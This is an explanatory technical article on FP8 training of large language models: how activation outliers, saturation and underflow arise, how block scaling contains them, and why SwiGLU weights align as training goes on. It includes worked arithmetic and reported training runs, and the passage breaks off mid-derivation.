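# Activation Outliers in FP8 Training of Large Models, and the Use of Smoothing and Hadamard Rotation to Contain Them

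## How do FP8 numbers and transformer layers work?

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input, unlike weights, which it learns and stores. An activation outlier is an activation far larger than those around it. Trained language models commonly produce outliers, and 16-bit arithmetic can represent them. They become a problem in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that developers use to speed up training, because FP8 covers a narrow range and one very large value can make rounding less accurate for every value converted with it.

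Engineers can contain outliers by converting numbers in smaller groups, or by changing the network or its training so that fewer outliers arise. Smoothing, of which Smooth-SwiGLU is the best-known version, rescales the worst-affected values just before conversion. Hadamard rotation multiplies a vector by a Hadamard matrix, which spreads one large value over many positions.

FP8 is attractive because it speeds up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Recent processors multiply 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as numbers in BF16, the usual 16-bit baseline. Wehrstedt's *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell* gives peak rates for NVIDIA's Hopper generation of 989 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8, and for Blackwell of 2,568 and 5,135. For the newer Rubin processor, NVIDIA lists 4,000 in BF16 and 17,500 in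 FP8, a ratio of about 4.4.

Real runs gain much less, since only the matrix multiplications get faster. In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) measured up to 34% more throughput on Intel's Gaudi2 processors. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025) report 35–40% on an 8-billion-parameter model. Whether FP8 saves memory is less clear. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes storing activations in FP8 until the backward pass needs them, which cuts memory use considerably. But Wehrstedt, a Meta researcher, warns that training sometimes holds several copies of the same tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix) in different precisions.

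### The two FP8 formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. It has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, and its value is ±1.mantissa × 2^exponent. More exponent bits give a wider range, while more mantissa bits give finer spacing between neighbouring numbers.

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022) defines two 8-bit formats, each with one sign bit. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, while E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits. The highest exponent field in E4M3 is 15, and subtracting the format's fixed offset of 7 gives a scale of 2⁸. The largest mantissa available at that scale is 1.75, so the largest E4M3 number is 1.75 × 256 = 448. The smallest positive normal number is 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. Below that, the format drops the leading 1 and values decrease in equal steps of 2⁻⁹, so the smallest positive value is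 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002.

Micikevicius and colleagues raised the maximum of E4M3 from 240 to 448 by dropping infinities and keeping a single "not a number" pattern for each sign, which freed codes for larger values. The maximum therefore differs between papers. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (Perez, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company Graphcore, uses a variant that still stops at 240.

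| Format | Exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest nonzero value | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10⁻³⁸ (normal form) | about 10⁷⁶ |
| E5M2 | 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁶ | about 3.8 billion |
| E4M3 | 4 / 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁹ | 229,376 |
| INT8 | none (integer) | 127 | 1 | 127 |

INT8, the 8-bit integer format, has 127 positive values, and E4M3 has 126. INT8 spaces its values evenly, whereas E4M3 places eight in every doubling above 2⁻⁶, so its values are dense near zero and sparse at the top, where the last few are 352, 384, 416 and 448. A tensor with many small values and a few large ones therefore fits E4M3 far better than INT8, as NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8* also argues. This means FP8 leaves less to fix for outlier remedies that have worked well in INT8.

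The extra range comes with coarse rounding. NVIDIA's *FP8 Current Scaling* illustrates this with the number 0.3952, which rounds to 0.3945 in BF16, 0.4063 in E4M3 and 0.3750 in E5M2. Rounding shifts a normal-range value by at most about 0.4% in BF16, 6% in E4M3 and 11% in E5M2.

Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2 for gradients, which training uses to update the weights. Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library for low-precision training, still follows this split by default when it uses a single scaling factor per tensor. DeepSeek instead used E4M3 throughout, and Wehrstedt reports that E5M2 gradients worked poorly in practice.

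### Scaling factors

Few tensors fit the FP8 range as they stand. A gradient tensor whose largest entry is 0.0007 would turn into zeros in E4M3, because every entry lies nearer to zero than to 2⁻⁹. The software therefore multiplies the tensor by a scaling factor before conversion and divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication. The usual choice brings the largest magnitude exactly to the top of the format:

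s = F_max / max|x|

F_max is 448 for E4M3, so the factor for that gradient tensor would be 640,000. Some papers, including *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), define the factor as the reciprocal and divide by it before conversion. If the multiplying factor is too large for the data, the biggest values saturate, meaning the conversion clips them to 448. Values that are still too small after scaling underflow, meaning they round to zero.

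Four terms describe how software picks the factor:

- Delayed scaling takes the factor from the maxima of earlier training steps.
- Dynamic scaling, also called current or just-in-time scaling, takes it from the tensor being converted.
- Per-tensor scaling applies one factor to a whole tensor.
- Block scaling gives each small block of the tensor a factor of its own.

Delayed scaling saves time by reading each tensor once. Dynamic per-tensor scaling reads it twice, first to find its maximum and then to convert it. Delayed scaling instead takes the scaling factor from a record of past maxima, which covers 1,024 steps by default according to NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling*. A value larger than any in the record gets clipped. Wehrstedt calls the method complex and prone to overflows, and says his group has abandoned it.

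Block sizes vary. DeepSeek's activation blocks hold 128 consecutive channels of a single token, and its weight blocks are 128 × 128. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have hardware support for MXFP8, which uses one power-of-two factor for every 32 consecutive values. NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* describes the 4-bit equivalent, NVFP4, which has blocks of 16. Smaller blocks are more accurate, but as Chen and colleagues note, they require storing more factors and make the code more complicated.

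### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, whose positions engineers call channels. In Llama 2 7B, a Meta model on which much FP8 research relies, the vector has 4,096 channels and passes through 32 blocks one after another. This running vector is the residual stream. In the common design each block adds to it twice:

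x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(Norm(x))

Blocks only add to the stream, so a large number that one block puts into a channel stays there until a later block cancels it.

Norm stands for normalisation. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiplies each channel by a learned gain. The division doesn't change the ratios between channels, so an outlier becomes smaller in absolute terms but, before the gains are applied, stays just as large relative to the other channels.

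Attention moves information between tokens. Linear layers, which are multiplications by a weight matrix, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies every query by the keys of the tokens it may attend to, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Another linear layer maps the average back into the residual stream.

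The feed-forward layer treats each token separately, and in most current models it uses SwiGLU, a gated activation function. For each hidden channel i, SwiGLU multiplies two projections of the same input x:

aᵢ = (x·w₁ᵢ)(x·w₂ᵢ) σ(x·w₂ᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vectors w₁ᵢ and w₂ᵢ are learned weights. The function σ acts as a gate: it is near 0 when x·w₂ᵢ is strongly negative and near 1 when it is strongly positive. An output projection w₃ then combines all the hidden channels and returns the result to the residual stream:

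output = Σᵢ aᵢ w₃ᵢ

Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden channels in each such layer. Multiplying the two projections can easily produce large outputs. If both equal 30, aᵢ is about 900, while a simpler activation function such as ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged, would give 30. Fishman and colleagues traced the collapse of a long FP8 run to these aᵢ values, which are the input to the w₃ layer.

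### The three products of a linear layer

Each linear layer needs three matrix multiplications per training step. X holds the layer's input for N token positions and H input channels, and W holds the weights for V output channels. G_Y is the gradient of the loss (the training error) with respect to the output Y. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the three products as follows.

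| Product | Formula | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Y = XWᵀ | (N × H)(H × V) = N × V |
| Input gradient | G_X = G_Y W | (N × V)(V × H) = N × H |
| Weight gradient | G_W = (G_Y)ᵀX | (V × N)(N × H) = V × H |

The forward product computes the layer's output. The input gradient passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the weight gradient determines the update to W. Since X enters both the forward and the weight-gradient products, an outlier in X affects both the output and the update to W.

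The forward product sums over the channels of each token in X, while the weight-gradient product sums over the tokens for each channel. This difference has no numerical effect when the whole tensor shares one scaling factor, but it matters with block scaling because the blocks have to run along the direction of the sum. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) sets out which block arrangement each product needs and concludes that one saved gradient requires both. The Olmo-core training codebase accordingly keeps two FP8 copies of every weight matrix, both derived from one 32-bit original. DeepSeek converts its saved activations from blocks of 128 channels to blocks of 128 tokens during the backward pass.

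Only the inputs of these products are in FP8. The hardware adds up the partial results at higher precision and returns Y, G_X and G_W in BF16 or FP32, the 32-bit format. Normalisation, the SwiGLU multiplication and the additions to the residual stream normally run in higher precision too. An activation of 900 therefore does no harm when SwiGLU creates it, but it may when the software converts it to FP8 for the w₃ layer.

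DeepSeek also kept several whole components in BF16 or FP32: the embedding (which turns tokens into vectors), the output head (which turns the final vectors into predictions), normalisation, the attention operators and the gates that route tokens among the model's sub-networks. The master copy of the weights and the accumulated gradients stayed at 32 bits. Keeping the attention multiplications at higher precision is common, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat FP8 attention as a separate and harder problem.

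An experiment by Micikevicius and colleagues shows why the residual stream usually stays out of FP8. They converted a 1.3-billion-parameter model, already trained in BF16, to E4M3 with one range setting shared by all tensors. When they converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications, several settings matched the original perplexity of 10.19 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When they also converted the residual additions, no setting was good enough, and the example they report had a perplexity of 12.59. Because the test didn't use a separate scaling factor for each tensor, it is better evidence of the spread of values in the stream than of what a well-scaled FP8 stream could do.

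### Outliers and kurtosis

An outlier is an activation far larger than the typical values in the same tensor. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) separates outliers into two kinds by size. Ordinary outliers are around 10. They may be unavoidable wherever a network multiplies two long vectors, and FP8 can handle them. Extreme outliers exceed about 1,000. Liang and colleagues found them in most layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, when they ran real text through it.

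A suitable scaling factor brings an outlier of 1,000 within E4M3's limit of 448, so it is slightly misleading to stress that 1,000 exceeds that limit. The danger in FP8 depends on how much the outlier exceeds the other values that share its scaling factor.

Kurtosis measures this and ignores the overall size of the numbers. For a vector x it is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square:

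kurt(x) = mean(x⁴) / (mean(x²))²

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compute it for each token's vector and average over all tokens. Unlike the textbook version, theirs does not subtract the mean first, because conversion to FP8 does not shift the numbers either. (Their paper prints the denominator as σ²[x²]. Read literally as the variance of x², that would make the ratio fall towards 1 as outliers grew, the opposite of the behaviour they describe, so the square of the mean must be what they intend.)

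A vector of 4,096 entries, all equal to 1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1, the minimum. Replacing one entry with 10 raises the kurtosis to 3.3, close to the value of 3 for normally distributed numbers. Replacing it with 1,000 raises the kurtosis to about 4,063. Kurtosis cannot exceed the length of the vector, so it hardly distinguishes an outlier of 1,000 from one of 10,000. It is better at detecting outliers while they are still growing, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues use it that way. In one failed FP8 run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values became abnormal after about 3 billion tokens, while the loss diverged at around 15 billion.

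## How does an outlier damage an FP8 calculation, and do smaller scaling blocks contain it?

FP8 conversion applies one scaling factor to a group of values, so an outlier can cause errors in two ways. If the software chose the factor before the outlier appeared, the conversion clips the outlier. If it chose the factor to fit the outlier, the outlier stays in range, but small values lose precision or become zero. Both errors are easy to reproduce by hand in E4M3.

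### Saturation with an out-of-date factor

Suppose the largest value entering a w₃ layer has been 50 in every recorded step. Delayed scaling then uses a factor of 448 / 50 = 8.96. In the current step, a SwiGLU channel produces 880. Multiplying by 8.96 gives 7,885, the conversion clips this to 448, and dividing by 8.96 returns 50. The layer therefore uses 50 instead of 880, so the channel's contribution to the residual stream is 17.6 times too small. The weight-gradient product uses the same converted input, so this token's share of the update to the channel's weights shrinks too. Ordinary values in the tensor change little; for example, 1 returns as 1.004.

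By the next step the record includes 880, so the factor drops to 0.509 and another outlier of that size is not clipped. If a tensor's outliers keep growing, however, clipping can recur. A safety margin helps little, because reducing the factor by a tenth only makes room for a rise from 50 to about 55.

Dynamic scaling prevents this failure by setting the factor to 0.509 in the same step. The outlier then scales to exactly 448, and after unscaling, 1 becomes 0.98 and 0.1 becomes 0.0997.

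Developers have largely, but not completely, moved to dynamic scaling. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's large-scale training library, still lists delayed scaling as a supported option and describes it as the fastest per-tensor method, but NVIDIA advises against it for precision reasons.

Some 2026 work still uses delayed scaling. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) uses it as a baseline in experiments on models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with a 16-step history and a safety margin of 0.9. The developers of ZGCM-1 paired it with a training penalty on outliers. Wehrstedt's 2026 remark that "we don't do this anymore" fairly describes Meta's practice and NVIDIA's advice, but not the field as a whole.

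### Underflow with a correct factor

Suppose that a tensor contains an outlier of 30,000 and that dynamic scaling has set the factor correctly, at 448 / 30,000 = 0.0149. The outlier converts exactly. A value of 1 becomes 0.0149 after scaling, which is below the normal range of E4M3, where the available numbers are multiples of 2⁻⁹. The nearest is 0.0156, which scales back to 1.05. A value of 0.1 scales back to 0.13, an error of 31%. Anything below about 0.065 becomes zero. Dynamic scaling cannot reduce these errors because the factor is already correct for this tensor.

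The same arithmetic works for any maximum M. Values above M / 28,672 keep the normal precision of E4M3, and values below M / 458,752 become zero. In INT8, values below M / 254 become zero.

| Largest value in the tensor | E4M3 keeps normal precision above | E4M3 rounds to zero below | INT8 rounds to zero below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0017 | 0.00011 | 0.20 |
| 880 | 0.031 | 0.0019 | 3.5 |
| 30,000 | 1.05 | 0.065 | 118 |

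E4M3 therefore tolerates outliers well as long as the scaling factor is up to date. An outlier of 880 barely affects a tensor of ordinary values in FP8, while in INT8 it causes every value below 3.5 to round to zero. An outlier must be tens of thousands of times larger than the values that matter before E4M3 conversion damages them.

In the forward product, most of the harm from the lost precision falls on tokens that contain no outlier. The output for the token that holds the outlier includes a term of 30,000 times a weight, so an error of 0.03 in a neighbouring channel usually makes little difference. The outputs for the other tokens are sums of ordinary values only, and per-tensor scaling has rounded every one of those values below about 2 to a multiple of 0.13.

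On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, an outlier can also do damage after the conversion, when the Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, add up the products. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a hardware paper by DeepSeek's engineers, they align 32 products to the largest exponent among them, keep 13 fraction bits and cut off the rest. A product smaller than roughly 1/8,192 of the largest one in its group therefore contributes nothing. With an outlier of 880 and equal weights, values below about 0.11 contribute nothing, although the conversion would have preserved values down to 0.002.

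The error can be noticeable even without outliers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a maximum relative error of nearly 2% for the product of two random matrices that share a dimension of 4,096. Newer chips add the products more precisely. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) cites measurements of 25 fraction bits for ordinary FP8 multiplication on Blackwell, compared with 13 or 14 on Hopper.

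### How block scaling confines the loss

Block scaling limits how many values an outlier can affect. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the input to a w₃ layer in Llama 2 7B holds about 45 million values. With per-tensor scaling, a single outlier with a value of 30,000 sets the rounding for all of them. In DeepSeek's scheme, each token's 11,008 hidden channels are split into 86 blocks of 128, so the outlier shares its scaling factor with 127 other values, compared with 31 in MXFP8.

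Smaller blocks don't reduce the rounding error inside the outlier's own block, where a value of 0.1 still returns as 0.13. But the blocks run along the direction in which the product sums, so the badly rounded values end up in the same sum as the outlier. The outlier usually dominates that sum, so the rounding errors matter least there. If the weight attached to the outlier's channel is tiny, however, the neighbouring channels may dominate the output, and their errors then matter.

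MXFP8's scaling factors are powers of two, which the chip can apply quickly by adjusting an exponent, but rounding to them loses a little range. According to Wehrstedt's slides, software computes an exact 32-bit scale and rounds it up to the next power of two so that nothing overflows. The largest value in a block then lands between 224 and 448 instead of exactly on 448. At worst, this doubles the threshold below which values become zero, a small loss when the format covers nearly 18 doublings.

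Smaller scaling blocks also allow a more precise format for gradients. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of FP8 training stability, earlier schemes used one scaling factor per row at the finest and kept the wider-range E5M2 for the backward pass. DeepSeek's engineers credit their blocks with making E4M3 workable there too, since a separate factor for each block supplies much of the range that E5M2's extra exponent bit would have given.

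### What the blocks cost

Hopper's FP8 multiplication instruction accepts no scaling factors, so software has to apply them separately. DeepSeek's code stops after every 128 products, copies the partial sum from the Tensor Cores to the chip's general-purpose cores, multiplies it by the block's factor and adds it to a 32-bit total. This pause also corrects the imprecise addition described above, and DeepSeek chose 128 because it was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without adding much overhead. The copying still slows the calculation. In both papers, DeepSeek asked chip makers to apply the factors inside the Tensor Cores, and its engineers cite Blackwell's MXFP8 support as an example of the right design.

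Chen and colleagues measured the effect on throughput in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Per-tensor FP8 trained up to 50% faster than BF16, while block scaling trained 10–20% faster. The figures cover only the training phase and come from one software library, TorchAO, so other implementations may do better. Even so, on hardware without built-in block support, a developer who chooses block scaling could lose more than half of the FP8 speed-up.

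Smaller blocks can, however, make conversion to FP8 faster. Wehrstedt points out that a small block fits into the chip's working memory, so the software can find its maximum and convert it in one step, without the second pass that per-tensor dynamic scaling needs. That weakens the main argument for delayed scaling. But the conversion is only fast if it is part of a neighbouring operation. On Hopper, DeepSeek's software instead had to read activations from main memory, write the FP8 version back and then read it again for the multiplication.

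Hopper also requires each input to an FP8 multiplication to be contiguous in memory along the dimension being summed. The three products of a linear layer use X, W and G_Y each in both orientations, so the software needs transposed copies. Blackwell removes this restriction, so per-tensor scaling no longer needs transposed copies, but MXFP8 still needs two copies with different blocking.

DeepSeek's square weight blocks avoid part of this problem. A 128 × 128 block covers the same 16,384 weights when the matrix is transposed, so the forward and input-gradient products use identical rounded weights. With one-dimensional blocks, the forward and backward copies round differently, and Wehrstedt warns that a weight could become zero in the forward pass but not in the backward pass. DeepSeek uses power-of-two scaling factors for some of the activations it regroups for the backward pass. These factors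 change only the exponent, so they add no rounding error of their own.

The scaling scheme also restricts tensor dimensions, which must be multiples of 16 for per-tensor scaling and DeepSeek-style blocks, and multiples of 32 for MXFP8. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks (the experts), so the number of tokens reaching an expert changes at every step and may not be one of these multiples. The software then has to pad with zeros or route a few extra tokens to that expert.

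### Evidence from long runs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the block scheme with BF16 on two mixture-of-experts models, one with about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion parameters trained on around 0.9 trillion. In both, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. DeepSeek then used the method to train the full V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, but did not repeat the BF16 comparison at that size because of the cost.

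These comparisons show that the full FP8 setup works, but they don't isolate the effect of the blocks. The FP8 runs combined block scaling with 32-bit accumulation, and the comparisons included no per-tensor run to test whether coarser scaling would have failed.

In a smaller experiment in the same report, DeepSeek tried square 128 × 128 blocks for the input-gradient product as well, which would have avoided regrouping between passes. A 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a test of around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek hypothesizes that gradients differ greatly in size from token to token. A square block puts 128 tokens under one scaling factor, so a token with large gradients makes the rounding coarser for the others, whereas a block of 128 channels belongs to a single token. The result also shows that the input gradient is sensitive to rounding, which is expected because each layer passes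 it on to the one before.

Ling 2.0, a family of models from Inclusion AI, uses the same block sizes and E4M3 format as DeepSeek. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling Team's technical report, covers models up to Ling-1T, which uses 51 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token. Across 900 billion tokens of Ling-1T training, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 baseline, with an average difference of about 0.1%, and benchmark scores did not differ significantly. FP8 raised utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves, by about 15%. That fits the 10–20% that Chen and colleagues measured for block scaling on much smaller models.

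The baseline comparison covers only 900 billion tokens, about 4.5% of the 20 trillion that the Ling Team describes using for pretraining. The completed FP8 run is good evidence that nothing went badly wrong afterwards, but it doesn't rule out a small gap between FP8 and the baseline opening late in training. That matters because outliers tend to grow with training.

The Ling Team also tracked two measures of numerical error during training. Underflow is the share of a matrix's elements that became zero on conversion. Distortion, the team's term, is the cosine similarity between a matrix before conversion and the same matrix converted and scaled back, where 1 means the direction is unchanged. In Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, both measures stayed at acceptable levels for the activations and gradients used in the forward and input-gradient products. Errors rose in the last layers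 when the software regrouped the gradients for the weight-gradient product. After recomputing the affected products at high precision, the team concluded that these errors had a negligible effect on training. A weight gradient is used only to update one weight matrix, so its errors do not pass from layer to layer as an input gradient's do. This is consistent with DeepSeek's failed experiment.

Even with blocks, the Ling Team found severe outliers in early experiments, in both the activations and the gradients of the attention layer that produces queries, keys and values. They grew with depth and caused large conversion errors there. The team added QKNorm, which normalises queries and keys before the model compares them, and errors fell in every FP8 component of the network. Ling-1T's result is therefore evidence for blocks together with a change to the architecture that reduces outliers.

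*Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, is an example of MXFP8 in use on Blackwell chips. The model has 314 billion parameters, of which it uses 13.2 billion per token, and was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Motif applied MXFP8 only to the experts, where much of the computation takes place, and kept the master weights, accumulated gradients, routing scores and optimiser states in FP32.

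Motif's engineers also halved the traffic between GPUs needed for MXFP8's two weight copies. They spread the weights over many GPUs, and each GPU must collect the pieces it needs before it can multiply. Sending both the row-wise and column-wise copies takes two bytes per weight, as much as BF16, so NVIDIA's library sends BF16 instead. Motif sent only the row-wise copy and had each GPU convert it into the column-wise one. The converted copy is rounded twice instead of once, but Motif reports that the extra error had no measurable effect on stability or final quality.

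Motif 3 provides less evidence about outliers than its size suggests, because its architecture limits them. The experts replace SwiGLU's usual gate with a normalised function that limits large activations, and Motif changed the residual connections after it saw outliers accumulating across layers. The run shows that selective MXFP8 can work for a large model throughout a long training run, but not how MXFP8 would handle outliers that were free to grow. Motif's account of the low-precision scheme also gives no loss comparison with a BF16 run.

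### A per-tensor trial that failed

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a contrary case, an FP8 trial during the training of Apertus, a family of open models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. After training the 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 for about 8 trillion tokens, the team switched all the linear layers, including those in attention, to FP8 with dynamic per-tensor scaling. Throughput rose 26.3%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU.

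The loss immediately rose by about 0.01. If the loss was about 2, as in the team's smaller test models, that is a 0.5% increase, twice the largest gap that DeepSeek and the Ling Team reported. Training looked stable for another 300 billion tokens, then the loss rose substantially and the gradients became more erratic. The team switched back to BF16 and completed the run.

The scaling was dynamic, so an out-of-date factor cannot explain the failure. Underflow from large outliers is a plausible cause, especially because the network had developed them over 8 trillion tokens of training in BF16, where they do little harm. The team's later work supports this explanation, since changing the order of normalisation layers reduced outliers and made FP8 training more stable. But the trial did not isolate the cause. The coarser rounding of E5M2, the usual gradient format in per-tensor FP8, may have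 contributed. The team also doubled the batch size after about 8 trillion tokens, but this probably did not cause the failure because the BF16 run was stable with the larger batch.

These failures can take a long time to appear. Apertus trained for 300 billion tokens before the serious rise, DeepSeek's square-block model diverged in a test of about that length, and the Llama 2 7B run that Fishman and colleagues saw collapse had also begun normally. All three would probably have passed a trial of a few billion tokens. The DeepSeek and Ling comparisons ran for roughly 0.9 to 1.3 trillion tokens, long enough to catch failures on this timescale.

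The Apertus and Ling-1T runs show that FP8 training can be unstable even with a correct per-tensor scaling factor, and that block scaling can stay close to BF16 for much longer than the Apertus trial lasted. These two runs alone cannot settle the choice between per-tensor and block scaling, because the models also differ in size, architecture, data and the point at which FP8 began.

### Instability that blocks do not cure

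Block scaling addresses errors in values that share a scaling factor with an outlier, but it does not remove the ordinary rounding error of an 8-bit format. Some training methods are unusually sensitive to that error. Chen and colleagues found an example in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model generates answers, receives scores for them and learns to produce more of the high-scoring ones.

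In one experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on mathematics problems, with answers generated in FP8. The training step used either BF16 or one of three FP8 schemes, which had one scaling factor per tensor, per row, or per block. The run was stable with BF16 training. With every FP8 scheme, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how uncertain its word choices are, surged after about 100 steps, and some answers became garbled. Smaller blocks made the surge milder but didn't prevent it.

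| Training precision | Average score, standard method | Average score, with corrected clipping |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58.2 | – |
| FP8, per tensor | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| FP8, per row | 47.0 | 56.5 |
| FP8, per block | 54.1 | 58.6 |

The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, and all four runs used FP8 to generate the answers. Block scaling recovers about two thirds of what per-tensor scaling loses, and leaves a gap of around four points.

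Chen and colleagues traced the rest to a rule in the learning algorithm. For each token, the algorithm computes an importance ratio, which is the probability the current model gives the token divided by the probability an earlier version gave it. To prevent large jumps, the algorithm ignores a token once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. For a token in a bad answer, it stops pushing the probability down once the ratio falls below 0.8.

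FP8 introduces a small error into each of the two probabilities, and dividing one by the other enlarges that error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. This pushes many ratios below 0.8 when their true values are above it, so the algorithm drops tokens it should penalise. In the later stages of training, nearly 90% of the tokens wrongly dropped at this limit came from the high-entropy answers. Garbled answers therefore went uncorrected and became more common. Even with block scaling, the algorithm clipped nearly four times as many tokens as it did in BF16.

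When the researchers lowered the limit from 0.8 to 0.6 in the per-row run, the entropy surge disappeared, which supports this explanation, but the model became too cautious and earned lower rewards. Their solution was to recalculate both clipping limits every 20 steps from BF16 reference passes, so that FP8 training drops about the same share of tokens in bad answers as BF16 would. With this change, block scaling matched BF16 and the coarser schemes regained most of what they had lost, although the scaling factors stayed the same.

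The problem was smaller in Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that wrote much shorter answers. Its average score was 51.2 with BF16 training, 50.8 with block scaling and 49.1 with per-tensor scaling. Scaling granularity still matters after the correction, since block scaling scored higher than the coarser schemes in both models. But a developer who looked only for outliers when an FP8 run like this failed would miss most of the cause.

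## Why do SwiGLU layers produce larger outliers as training goes on?

Several of the FP8 failures described so far came after hundreds of billions of tokens of apparently normal training, so their cause probably builds up slowly. Fishman and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found one such cause in the SwiGLU layer. In a few hidden channels, the weight vectors w₁ and w₂ gradually turn until they lie along the same line. The channel then roughly squares its input, which makes its largest outputs much larger.

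The largest activation in each layer was recorded over 128 training steps, once at the start of a Llama 2 7B run and once after 200 billion tokens. At the start, the maxima barely changed from step to step. After 200 billion tokens, some layers occasionally produced far larger values. Delayed scaling tends to clip isolated spikes like these.

### Linear and quadratic growth

Suppose an input x becomes c times longer without changing direction. ReLU and GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU) each act on a single projection x·w, and for large positive projections they return almost exactly what they received. Their output grows about c-fold. SwiGLU multiplies two projections that each grow c-fold, so once the gate σ(x·w₂) is close to 1, the output grows c²-fold. The difference is easiest to see when w₁ and w₂ are identical:

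| Projection x·w | ReLU | GELU | SwiGLU with w₁ = w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Growth in the weights has the same effect. Doubling w doubles a large ReLU output, while doubling both w₁ and w₂ quadruples the SwiGLU output.

SwiGLU's output can grow quadratically even if its two weight vectors aren't aligned, as long as the input opens the gate and has a nonzero projection on both vectors. For inputs of a fixed length, the largest possible product of the two projections is proportional to ‖w₁‖‖w₂‖(1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so going from perpendicular to parallel only doubles the maximum.

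Alignment has a much bigger effect on how often a channel gets near that ceiling. Suppose each projection is normally distributed across tokens with a standard deviation of 1. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and the projections are independent, an output beyond ±20 requires both projections to be unusually large on the same token, which happens about once in 6 billion tokens. If the vectors are identical, one unusually large projection is enough, which happens about once in 300,000 tokens. Real projections are not normally distributed, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a channel could go from almost never spiking to spiking regularly.

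Vectors that point in opposite directions produce outliers that are just as large but negative, because the output is about −(x·w₂)² when the gate is open.

### The alignment theorem

Fishman and colleagues give a theorem to explain why the vectors should align at all. It concerns a single SwiGLU channel inside a larger network. The index n runs over training samples, and xₙ is the channel's input for sample n. The channel's output is

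aₙ = (xₙ·w₁)(xₙ·w₂) σ(xₙ·w₂)

Training minimises the loss plus an ℓ2 penalty, which charges for the squared length of the weights:

Σₙ ℓₙ(aₙ) + (μ/2)(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²)

Here ℓₙ is the loss on sample n, and μ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The parameters of the rest of the network stay fixed in this argument. The derivative of ℓₙ with respect to aₙ is δₙ. A negative δₙ means a larger output would reduce the loss on that sample.

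At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ both vanish:

Σₙ δₙ σ(xₙ·w₂)(xₙ·w₂) xₙ + μw₁ = 0

Σₙ δₙ [σ(xₙ·w₂) + (xₙ·w₂) σ′(xₙ·w₂)] (xₙ·w₁) xₙ + μw₂ = 0

The equations are symmetric except for the term containing σ′, the slope of the gate. The theorem therefore assumes that σ′(xₙ·w₂) tends to zero for every sample, meaning that the gate becomes either fully open or fully shut for every input. Since σ′(z) shrinks exponentially as z moves away from zero, the product zσ′(z) also tends to zero, and so does the extra term.

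Now define λₙ = −δₙ σ(xₙ·w₂)/μ and collect the samples into one matrix, A = Σₙ λₙ xₙxₙᵀ. The two equations become

w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁

Each xₙxₙᵀ is symmetric, so A is too. Substituting one equation into the other gives w₁ = A²w₁ and w₂ = A²w₂. Fishman and colleagues conclude that w₁ and w₂ are both eigenvectors of A (vectors that A only stretches or flips) with the same eigenvalue (the stretching factor), either 1 or −1. If the eigenvalue is 1, then w₁ = w₂. If it is −1, then w₁ = −w₂.

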